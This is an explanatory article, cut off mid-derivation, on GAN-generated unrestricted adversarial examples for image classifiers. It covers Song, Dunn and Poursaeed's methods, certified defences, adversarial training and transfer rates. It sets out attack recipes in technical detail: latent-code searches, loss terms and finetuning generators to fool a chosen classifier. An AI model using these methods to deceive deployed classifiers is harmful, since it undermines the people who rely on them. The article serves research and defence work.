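# GANs trained to produce unrestricted adversarial examples, and whether different classifiers fail on the same inputs

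## Adversarial examples, unrestricted adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that people label correctly but a machine-learning system labels wrongly, usually because someone designed it to cause that error. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that score an image for each class on a fixed list and choose the class with the highest score. Researchers first made adversarial examples by altering existing images very slightly. Around 2018, some began to make entirely new images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks that learn from a collection of images to produce more of the same kind. Both kinds of adversarial example are usually made to fool one particular classifier, and other classifiers may or may not get the same images wrong.

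*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration, in which a tiny change to the pixel values of a panda photograph makes GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, label it a gibbon. GoogLeNet's scores were 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it, figures repeated in the overview *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The change was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and people see no difference between the two pictures.

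The effect of the shift depends on its direction. Training minimizes the loss $J$, which measures how badly the classifier does on an image with a known label. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixels shows whether raising each pixel value would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, so the added noise is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. In a linear classifier with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, this changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

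The experiments on GAN-made images and on transfer draw mainly on five public datasets:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28×28 pixels, ten classes.
- SVHN: digits from street-level photographs of house numbers, also ten classes.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces, here with the two-class task of telling female from male.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane and frog.
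- ImageNet: larger photographs, in 1,000 classes in the usual version.

### Two definitions

"Very slightly" is usually measured by the max norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Another measure is the Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker may use any perturbation whose norm is at most a bound $\epsilon$. *VanillaBench* (2026), which takes its models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, lists max-norm bounds of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, on a scale where 0 is black and 255/255 is full brightness. Work on MNIST allows much larger changes, often 0.1 or 0.3 of the whole range, because the digits stay legible.

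Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put the old and the new kind of example into one notation. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\mathcal{T}$ a set of test images. Let $o$ be the oracle, an ideal labeller that gives an image its true class, and $\mathcal{O}$ the set of images that the oracle can label. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

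$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x-x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

In words: somewhere in the test set there is an image $x'$ that the classifier gets right, $x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of it and has the same true class, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

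The second definition requires only $o(x) \neq f(x)$, which is also the last clause of the first, so everything in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is also in $\mathcal{A}_u$. A newly written 7 that the classifier labels as a 1 is in $\mathcal{A}_u$ but not in $\mathcal{A}_p$ if no test image is near it.

The second set is very wide. Its definition doesn't require an adversary, so it contains every mistake the classifier makes on an image with a clear label, including ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs. Its width also depends on $\mathcal{O}$. Song and colleagues take $\mathcal{O}$ to be the images that look realistic to people, whereas Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, include any image with a recognisable class, so a crude and obviously synthetic 7 still counts.

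### Where the label comes from

The old definition bounds how much an image can change, so the altered image keeps the original's label without anyone consulting the oracle. For example, an invisibly altered photograph of a panda is still labelled a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". Without the bound, there is no nearby labelled image to copy from.

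A GAN supplies a substitute for the true label: the intended label, which is the class it was given when it generated the image. But GANs sometimes produce an image that looks like a different class. Suppose the intended label is 3, the image looks like an 8, and the classifier answers 8. Judged by the intended label, this is a successful attack, even though the classifier was right. People therefore have to check the images, as they also had to in the contest that *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed under the same name.

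Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and took the majority answer as the true label. Workers could also click "N/A" if an image was not legitimate or fitted no class. When MNIST's own images went through the same procedure, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. This suggests the workers were reliable, but real MNIST digits are among the easiest images to label, and a generated digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is harder. Song and colleagues chose MNIST, SVHN and CelebA partly because workers are less certain how to label CIFAR-10 images.

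### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a latent code, a vector of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator scores how real an image looks, whether it comes from the training set or the generator. The two train at the same time. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. After training, the generator can produce new images from new latent codes without the discriminator.

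This game is unstable in practice. A discriminator that becomes too good gives the generator almost no gradient to learn from. The Wasserstein GAN changes what the discriminator, now called the critic, measures. Picture the real images and the generated ones as two heaps of sand; the Wasserstein distance is the least work, mass times distance, that turns one heap into the other. The gap between the critic's average score on real images and its average score on generated ones can measure this distance, but only if the critic's score never changes faster than the image does (mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz). The first version enforced the condition by clipping the critic's weights to a fixed range, which works badly. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced the clipping with a penalty, and their critic $D$ minimises

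$$L = \mathbb{E}[D(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big].$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a generated image and $x$ a real one, so minimizing the first two terms trains the critic to give generated images low scores and real images high ones. The third term is the gradient penalty, which grows as the slope of the critic's score at $\hat{x}$, a random point on a straight line between a real and a generated image, moves away from 1. Gulrajani and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$ throughout. To test the method, they drew 200 network designs at random and trained each one twice, once with their loss and once with the original GAN loss. The pass mark was 5.0 on a common automatic score of image quality. Of the 200 designs, 147 passed only with the new loss, none only with the old one, 42 with both and 11 with neither. Both Song's group and Dunn's build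 on this version.

A plain GAN gives no control over the class of the image it generates. *Image Generation Models* (2026), in its history of the field, describes Mirza and Osindero's conditional GAN, in which the generator and the discriminator both receive the class label as an extra input. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) kept the label as an input to the generator but made it an output of the discriminator. The discriminator in their AC-GAN therefore predicts both whether an image is real or fake and which class it belongs to, and the part that predicts the class is called the auxiliary classifier. Let $L_S$ measure how well the discriminator identifies an image's source (real or fake), and $L_C$ how well it identifies the class. Training pushes the discriminator to raise $L_S + L_C$ and the generator to raise $L_C - L_S$,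 so both networks are trained to make the class identifiable, while the generator is also trained to make its images hard to tell from real ones.

That cooperation ties the image to the intended label, but only as judged by another network. Odena and colleagues also ran their ImageNet samples through Inception, a separate classifier trained on real photographs. Inception assigned the intended class to 10.1% of the samples at 128×128 pixels, against 81% of real training images at that resolution. They took the shortfall as a measure of how poor the samples were, which was surely right in 2016. An attacker would count the same kind of disagreement, between the label fed to the generator and a classifier's answer, as the classifier's failure. We can't tell which reading is correct from the numbers alone, which is the main reason human labels are so important in work with GANs.

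### Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut an MNIST network's error on their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later work adopted the version from Madry and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Each training step searches within a size limit for the perturbation that most increases the classifier's loss on an image, then trains the classifier on the perturbed image instead of the clean one. The resulting resistance is empirical and not guaranteed, because the search may miss the worst perturbation and a better attack may find it later.

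A certified defence removes that doubt, within limits. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) consider all the outputs a network could produce as an image varies within the bound. That set is hard to search, so they enclose it in a larger, convex set that is easier to search. If every point in the larger set gives the same classification, no perturbation within the bound can change it. The method can fail to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one. On MNIST, they trained a classifier with a provable error below 5.8% under every perturbation smaller than 0.1 in the max norm.

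*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sorts current methods into three families. Relaxation methods, like Wong and Kolter's, enclose the possible outputs. Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The guarantees are still modest. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an earlier Lipschitz network that gets 71.6% of CIFAR-10 images right without an attack. The share with a certificate falls to 64.0%, 56.4% and then 49.0% as the bound on changes to the image rises to 108/255. That bound is Euclidean and covers the whole image, so changing one colour value of one pixel by 108 of its 255 steps is enough to reach it.

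All these proofs cover only a small neighbourhood of a given image. A digit that a GAN generates from scratch normally lies outside the neighbourhoods of the test images, so their certificates do not apply to it. One could run the procedure on the new digit itself, but it can prove only that the classifier gives the same answer for nearby images, not that the answer is correct. Wong and Kolter note that the network could still be predicting the wrong class. Song and colleagues therefore do not claim that fooling a certified classifier with generated images breaks its certificate.

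### Source, target and transfer rate

The attacker builds images to fool the source classifier, and somebody then tries the same images on a different one, the target classifier. (Usage varies. Song's and Dunn's groups use "target" for the classifier under attack, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls the source the "surrogate" and the target the "victim".) An attacker with full access to a classifier can read its parameters and compute gradients through it, as in the panda example. In a transfer-only attack, the attacker has full access to the source but cannot even submit images to the target. Other attacks fall between these two, with the attacker querying the target and learning from its outputs.

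The transfer rate is the share of the images made for the source that the target also gets wrong. For a set $A$ of such images and a target $g$ it is

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} \mathbb{1}[\,g(x) \neq o(x)\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. This is the untargeted count, in which any wrong class will do. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, and succeeds on the target only if the target gives that very class. The choice of count and of bound can change the result beyond recognition. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tried seven attacks from one ImageNet classifier on three others. The best of them had an average transfer rate of 71.9% with a max-norm bound of 16/255, and 14.3% with 4/255. With the larger bound but the targeted count, the best average was 11.7%.

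Even a carefully defined transfer rate is hard to interpret without the target's ordinary error rate. In a hypothetical case, a GAN produces 1,000 images that fool the source classifier, and people confirm all the labels. Two target classifiers then classify these images and 1,000 new ones from the same GAN. The new images also have confirmed labels, but nobody selected or optimised them to fool any classifier.

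| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 1,000 fresh images | 110 | 2 |
| Mistakes on 1,000 images made for the source | 120 | 40 |
| Transfer rate | 12% | 4% |

If the source's and target's mistakes were unrelated, the transfer rate would equal the target's ordinary error rate on such images. Target A has three times the transfer rate of target B, but almost all of it comes from A's ordinary errors on this GAN's output. A makes only ten more mistakes per thousand on the images made for the source than on fresh ones, which could be chance. Target B makes twenty times as many mistakes on the images made for the source as on fresh ones, so the evidence that two classifiers share failures comes from B.

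A target's baseline error rate should be measured on generated images rather than on the standard test set. Target A might misclassify only 1% of the standard test set, and its 12% would then look like strong transfer, when the real cause is that generated images are unfamiliar to it. For perturbation attacks, Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only images that every classifier in the comparison labels correctly before the attack, so any later mistake is due to the perturbation. An image made from scratch has no original to check, so the nearest equivalent is a control group like the one in the table, from the same generator and with labels from the same kind of judges.

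## Song and colleagues, 2018: searching a fixed GAN for images a classifier gets wrong

A trained GAN can generate any number of new images, and a classifier will probably get some of them wrong. An attacker can search the GAN's latent codes for those images without changing the GAN. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) ran an early search of this kind in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, starting from a real image each time.

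### Searching near a real image

Zhao and colleagues begin with a test image $x$, for instance a handwritten 5. They need the latent code that would produce it, but a generator $G$ only turns codes into images. So they train a separate network, the inverter $I$, to go from images to codes. Its training pushes $G(I(x))$ to look like $x$, and $I(G(z))$ to come out close to $z$. The adversarial image is then

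$$x^* = G(z^*), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \ \text{ subject to }\ f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

In words, it is the image from the nearest latent code that changes the classifier's answer. To find it, they sample 5,000 codes very close to $I(x)$ and run the classifier on the resulting images. If every answer stays the same, they widen the range by 0.01 and sample again. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on a random forest (a vote among decision trees), which has none.

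On 100 MNIST test digits, the average distance to such a code was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, an early convolutional network with 98.71% accuracy. Higher accuracy also went with longer distances among 80 other classifiers. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the distance could help evaluate classifiers even without labelled data.

The formula has no oracle in it. It requires only that the classifier's answer change, and a changed answer is a mistake only if the true class stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this for small moves in latent space, and that larger moves sometimes gave images that looked like another class. An accurate classifier may therefore have a long distance because its answer changes where the digit itself does. Their pilot study with people didn't test this, because nobody had to name the digit. It collected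 13 responses per question on 20 digits, and 88% of the answers said that the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% for LeNet. In another experiment, on photographs of churches and towers, the images that changed the answer from "church" to "tower" had sharper roofs and narrower buildings, or a tower where a tree had been, so a classifier that labels such a picture "tower" may well be right.

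### The attack step by step

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Examples*, as they titled the first draft of their paper, dropped the real image and asked people for the label. Their attack has five steps:

1. Train an AC-GAN with the gradient penalty. They used every image in each dataset, including the test images, on the assumption that attackers can get hold of plenty of data. They trained their own classifiers on the training images only.
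2. Choose an intended label $y$ and a wrong class $t$.
3. Draw a random latent code $z^0$.
4. Starting from $z^0$, adjust the code $z$ by gradient descent, for 100 to 500 steps, to lower a loss $\mathcal{L}$.
5. Generate the image. Keep it if the source classifier answers $t$, and otherwise go back to step 3.

Both the GAN and the classifier stay fixed during the search, and only the latent code changes. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms,

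$$\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2.$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count. The first term is for fooling the source classifier $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log p\big(f(g(z,y)) = t\big).$$

Here $g(z,y)$ is the generated image and $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns. The term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class $t$. For an untargeted attack, Song's group replaced it with $-\max_{y' \neq y} \log p(f(g(z,y)) = y')$, so the search raises the probability of whichever wrong class is currently most likely.

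The second term keeps the code near its starting point. For a code with $d$ entries,

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0|,\ \epsilon\}.$$

An entry can move by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the distance. The term is meant to keep the images varied, since without it, searches from different starting codes could all end at much the same image.

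The third term brings in the AC-GAN's auxiliary classifier $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log p\big(c(g(z,y)) = y\big).$$

The loss term weighted by $\lambda_2$ is low when the auxiliary classifier $c$ still assigns the intended label. If the intended label is 3 and the wrong class is 8, the search is meant to find an image that $f$ labels 8 and $c$ labels 3. But in the settings that Song and colleagues list, $\lambda_2$ is 100 for SVHN and CelebA and 0 for every MNIST run, so on MNIST the auxiliary classifier helped to train the GAN but had no part in the search.

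Song and colleagues explain why such images should exist near a random latent code by reusing the linear argument from the panda example. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in the latent code, shifting all $d$ entries by $\epsilon$ in the right directions changes the score by an amount that grows with $d$. But shifting the latent code, unlike shifting pixel values, may change which digit the image shows. They therefore argue in their appendix that small input changes affect a generator's outputs less than a classifier's, because a generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. For a random matrix with independent, bounded entries, they prove an upper bound on the average change per output. This bound falls as the number of outputs grows and rises with the number of inputs. If trained networks behave the same way, a disagreement between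 the classifier and the intended label is more likely to be an error by the classifier than by the generator.

This is weak support. The weights of a trained network are not independent, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. The average over all pixels is also the wrong quantity to bound, because closing two small gaps turns a 3 into an 8 while changing few pixels.

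### Adding noise to the generated image

In a second version of the attack, the search can also alter the pixels directly. The image becomes

$$g(z,y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ has one entry per pixel value. The function $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so no value changes by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. Gradient descent adjusts $z$ and $\tau$ together. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, considered this nearly equivalent to running the latent search first and an ordinary perturbation attack afterwards.

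Ordinary perturbation attacks are a special case of this formula, in which the generator is a lookup table and the latent code is the number of a test image in class $y$. A very large $\lambda_1$ keeps the search at the image it started with, and $\lambda_2$ is 0. The formula then reduces to a search for bounded noise that makes the classifier mislabel that image. This is essentially the objective of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard perturbation attack, which repeats the panda attack in small steps and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.

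### What the success rates measure

Step 5 discards every image that the source classifier gets right, so the judges see only images that have already fooled it. The "success rate" is the share of these images to which a majority of the five judges gave the intended label. It measures how well the generator preserves the intended class while the search pushes the image away from it, and it doesn't count failed searches. An attack on a classifier that gets only one generated digit in a million wrong could therefore still have a success rate near 90%, if the attacker searched long enough.

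Song and colleagues first attacked two certified classifiers for MNIST, with 1,000 untargeted images per digit and no added noise. The attack succeeded 86.6% of the time against the classifier from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), and 88.8% of the time against Wong and Kolter's. For images with the intended label 1, the success rates were only 48.3% and 57.3%, while no other digit had a rate below 80%. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so the search probably can't change much before people see something else.

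They then ran targeted attacks on three adversarially trained classifiers, with 100 images for each pair of intended label and wrong class. One was the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues released, and the other two were ResNets, a common type of deep image classifier. The last three columns give success rates.

| Source classifier | Accuracy on original images | PGD | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
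|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The noise, which was up to 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets, helped on SVHN and hurt on CelebA. Song and colleagues point out that the PGD column is only a rough reference, because those attacks were untargeted and limited to small perturbations. Another difference is that PGD's rate is the share of a fixed set of images on which the attack works, whereas the search can discard failed attempts.

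The labels are also less clear-cut than a majority vote makes them look. All five judges agreed on only about half of the images, and on around 55% for CelebA.

### The certificates still hold

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can raise their network's error on MNIST above 35%. For Wong and Kolter's network, the limit is 5.8%. Song and colleagues list these limits in the same table as their own success rates, and in their first draft they describe an attack that can "defeat" certified defences. But the 5.8% is an upper bound on the share of MNIST images that a small perturbation could make Wong and Kolter's network misclassify. The 88.8% success rate against that network is the share of already misclassified GAN images whose label people confirmed. The two figures can both be true because the generated digits are not small perturbations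 of MNIST images.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published Song and colleagues' paper, called these results "somewhat misleading" because the defences' designers had considered only perturbation attacks. The reviewer was right about the comparison, but the experiment does show that a network with a strong certificate can still mislabel many legible digits, which matters to anyone deploying one.

### A side-by-side test against large perturbations

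An attacker could also get past these certificates by making the perturbations larger. To test this, Song and colleagues raised PGD's bound until its success rates were close to those of their own attack. PGD reached 86.0% against Raghunathan's network with a bound of 0.31, and 83.5% against Wong and Kolter's with a bound of 0.2. Song and colleagues then paired each adversarial image with a random image from the dataset and asked people to pick out the synthetic one, so guessing would be right half the time.

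| Source classifier | PGD image picked out | GAN image picked out |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The GAN images were harder to spot, though people still identified more than three in four. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the GAN images also looked distorted, and that the PGD images were simply digits on a fuzzy background. Any noise is obvious on MNIST's plain black background, so the reviewer suggested repeating the test on a richer dataset such as CIFAR-10. The objection seems fair, because the test measures whether people can pick out the synthetic image. An unrestricted adversarial example only needs a clear label, which a 7 on a speckled background still has.

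Another reviewer at first recommended rejection for lack of originality and named two earlier uses of GANs that the submission had not cited. AdvGAN uses a GAN to produce adversarial perturbations, and DeepDGA uses one to generate domain names that get past a detector of malicious ones. In the published paper, Song and colleagues respond that AdvGAN's perturbations are small, so its designers could assume that the label stays the same, whereas Song's group had people check the labels. They add that domain names are arguably easier to generate than images. The reviewer was not sure about the point on domain names but raised the score slightly, and still wanted the group to tone down any claim to be the first to go beyond small perturbations.

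### Does the auxiliary classifier fail on different images?

The term $\mathcal{L}_2$ depends on an assumption about how two classifiers fail. Song and colleagues hypothesise that the auxiliary classifier is "relatively uncorrelated" with the classifier under attack, and that agreement with the auxiliary classifier will therefore help keep an image in its intended class.

With 3 as the intended label, the search might find a good 3 that the source classifier labels 8. If the auxiliary classifier labels it 3, $\mathcal{L}_2$ is low and the search continues in that direction. But if the auxiliary classifier also labels it 8, $\mathcal{L}_2$ is high and the search moves away from a genuine adversarial example. So the check works well only if the source classifier makes many mistakes that the auxiliary classifier does not.

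Even that isn't enough, because the search follows gradients through both networks and can also lower $\mathcal{L}_2$ by fooling the auxiliary classifier. If, say, the image has turned into an 8, and the source classifier correctly labels it 8 while the auxiliary classifier still labels it 3, only people can catch the error.

But an attacker who wants to fool an unseen classifier needs mistakes that classifiers share. A good 3 that both networks label 8 is promising because it has already fooled two classifiers, yet $\mathcal{L}_2$ steers the search away from it. Avoiding such images is compatible with fooling an unseen classifier only if that classifier fails more like the source classifier than the auxiliary classifier does. That is possible, since the auxiliary classifier trains together with the discriminator and the source classifier does not. But the auxiliary classifier learns the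 same task from much the same data, so there is no obvious reason to expect its mistakes to be the unusual ones.

The experiments don't test the hypothesis. No dataset has runs both with and without $\mathcal{L}_2$, so its effect on the labels is unknown. Some of the MNIST images fooled other classifiers, but these came from runs with $\lambda_2 = 0$, so they can't show whether the term reduces transfer.

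### A later search without the auxiliary classifier

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used no second classifier and searched a better generator, StyleGAN, which makes large, realistic photographs. StyleGAN has two kinds of internal variable. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the style variables control the viewpoint, furniture and colours, and the noise variables control fine detail. The attack generates an image, then changes one kind of variable in small gradient steps towards the class to which the source classifier assigns the lowest probability. It stops once the classifier is wrong, usually after 2 to 10 steps.

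Like Zhao's search, the method assumes that a short move in latent space doesn't change the class, but this time people checked that assumption. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 images from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects. The majority gave the intended label for 98.7% of the images with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered noise. The intended labels are much more reliable than Song's, which suggests that a good generator and a short search can replace $\mathcal{L}_2$, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ. Workers took 74.7% of StyleGAN's ordinary images for real photographs, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based adversarial images and 70.8% of the style-based ones.

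Poursaeed and colleagues also tested 800 of these images, made to fool Inception-v3, on a ResNet-50 certified by randomised smoothing. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on the noise-based adversarial images and 21.7% on the style-based ones. The transfer rates are therefore 62.2% and 78.3%, against an ordinary error rate of 36.9%. If the clean images were photographs and not unaltered StyleGAN output, part of the gap could arise because the ResNet-50 is less accurate on generated images in general. The gap is still large, and the coarser style-based changes transferred better than the finer noise-based ones. Poursaeed and colleagues describe this as breaking the certified defence, but the changes are far larger than those the certificate covers.

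### Training on the generated images

One of Song's reviewers thought it would be more natural to train the classifiers on the generated images than on PGD perturbations. Shah similarly asked in the Alignment Newsletter whether training on the generated images would defend against both this attack and the usual imperceptible perturbations.

Training a classifier on adversarial images helps a great deal against the same attack. In 2019, Poursaeed and colleagues trained an LSUN scene classifier on 400,000 clean images and 100,000 adversarial ones from StyleGAN. Its accuracy on adversarial test images rose from 0% to 81.2% for altered noise and 76.9% for altered style, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 87.7% to 87.6%. We would expect a score of exactly 0% if the test images had been made to fool the original classifier. If the retrained classifier was tested on those same images,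 its score is little evidence of how it would do against an attacker who searches again.

The best evidence for small perturbations comes from a follow-up, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which compared several kinds of training on LSUN. AdvProp, in the third row, trains on perturbed images but normalises clean and perturbed images separately inside the network. The figures are accuracies.

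| Trained on | Clean images | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Recolouring | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN adversarial images | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 52.3% | 47.8% |
| PGD perturbations | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 37.9% | 5.1% |
| Perturbations, with AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 38.5% | 6.0% |
| Spatial distortions | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 66.0% |

The answer to the second half of Shah's question is "partly". Training on StyleGAN images made the classifier considerably more resistant to PGD, which was not used in that training, but less so than training on perturbations did. A classifier trained on PGD perturbations had almost no resistance to the StyleGAN images, classifying only 6.3% of them correctly. Training on StyleGAN images also did not reduce accuracy on clean photographs, where the original classifier scored 88.9%. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute this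 to their images' realism. To keep the images realistic, they trained only on those that fooled the classifier within ten steps.

Song's own images worked less well as training data. When Poursaeed's group trained on them, accuracy on Song's adversarial images rose from 12.8% to 84.5% on MNIST, from 14.9% to 86.4% on SVHN and from 16.2% to 85.9% on CelebA, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.3, 1.4 and 1.1 percentage points. One reason they give is that requiring two classifiers to disagree makes the images worse. That could explain the losses on SVHN and CelebA, but if they kept Song's settings, the MNIST search had no such requirement, and clean accuracy fell about as much there. A less realistic GAN is the simpler explanation. The tests did not include small perturbations, so it is still unclear whether training on Song's images helps against those.

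Dunn and colleagues ran a stricter test, generating new images with Song's method throughout the classifier's training. The attack soon stopped working because its GAN never changes, so the classifier can learn to label the images the search can find correctly.

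## Dunn and colleagues, 2019: training the GAN itself against a classifier

Dunn and colleagues change the generator's weights, whereas Song's method keeps them fixed and searches for a latent code that works. They take a GAN that already produces recognisable images and continue training it, with the added aim of fooling one chosen source classifier. After this adversarial finetuning, a new latent code tends to produce a fooling image without a search. The paper first appeared in May 2019 as *Generating Realistic Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs using Dual-Objective GAN Training*. The revised version, under review for ICLR 2020 that October, dropped "Realistic" from its title and called the method adaptive.

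Dunn and colleagues estimate that their finetuned generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than Song's search, based on the number of passes through a network. Song's search takes 100 to 500 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the classifier, whereas the finetuned generator needs one forward pass.

The count leaves out the finetuning. One run on MNIST lasted 45,000 steps with 100 images per step, or 4.5 million single-image steps. Song's search could produce roughly 9,000 to 45,000 images in the same number of steps. Finetuning therefore saves work only if the attacker wants a very large number of images. A targeted attack also needs a separately finetuned generator for each wrong class, while a search can switch to another class by changing one term in its loss.

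### The untargeted and targeted losses

Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that the source classifier gives class $k$ on image $x$, and let $y$ be the intended label. The aim of an untargeted attack can be written as a margin,

$$L_{\text{adv}} = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x),$$

which is the intended class's lead over its strongest rival. It is positive while the classifier still gives the intended label and negative once a wrong class is ahead. For a targeted attack on class $t$, the margin is

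$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{k \neq t} f_k(x) - f_t(x),$$

which becomes negative only when $t$ itself has the highest score. Suppose a generated 3 scores 7 for "3", 5 for "8" and 1 for "5". The untargeted loss is 2, and the loss for an attack aimed at "5" is 6. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, use the targeted form with a constant added, so that their search stops only when the wrong class leads by at least that amount.

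Neither formula includes the oracle. A generator given the label 3 could lower both losses by drawing an 8, and only the ordinary GAN loss discourages this. For MNIST, Dunn's group built a discriminator with two outputs: a Wasserstein critic with the gradient penalty, which receives the image and the label, and an auxiliary classifier, which receives only the image and predicts the label. A clear 8 with the intended label 3 should score poorly on both outputs.

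As in Song's loss, the auxiliary classifier also steers the attack away from mistakes it shares with the source classifier, which may make the images less likely to fool other classifiers.

### Why adding the two losses fails

The obvious way to finetune is to minimise $L_{\text{gan}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{gan}}$ is the generator's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the fooling loss and $\lambda$ is a weight. This can work at first, while the generator can still change images to fool the classifier without making them look much less realistic. But those changes run out, and the discriminator keeps learning. If the fooling images share a feature that real digits lack, such as a faint gap in a stroke, the discriminator can learn to treat it as a sign of a fake. The two losses' gradients then come to point in opposite directions, because the GAN loss pushes the generator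 to close the gap while the fooling loss pushes it to widen it.

Adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't solve this. Suppose that widening the gap by one unit raises the GAN loss by 2 and lowers the fooling loss by 2. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum doesn't change, so training doesn't push the gap either way. With $\lambda = 1.5$ the generator keeps widening the gap however bad the digit looks, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it closes the gap, which ends the attack. Real losses are not this linear, so a compromise may exist, but its images can easily be neither good digits nor reliable at fooling the classifier.

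### Pretraining, a product loss and an attack rate

Dunn and colleagues deal with the conflict in three ways. First, they begin the attack only after the GAN has learned to draw realistic images. An untrained generator produces noise, and a classifier can assign almost any class to noise, so a generator trained on both aims from the start could learn to fool the classifier before it learned to draw a digit.

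They also multiply the two losses instead of adding them. A product makes sense only if both factors are positive, since lowering one factor would otherwise raise the product whenever the other was negative. Both the Wasserstein loss and the margin can be negative, so an increasing function $s$ first makes them positive:

$$L = s(L_{\text{gan}})\, s(L_{\text{adv}}).$$

By the product rule, the gradient for one image is

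$$\nabla L = s'(L_{\text{gan}})\, s(L_{\text{adv}})\, \nabla L_{\text{gan}} + s(L_{\text{gan}})\, s'(L_{\text{adv}})\, \nabla L_{\text{adv}}.$$

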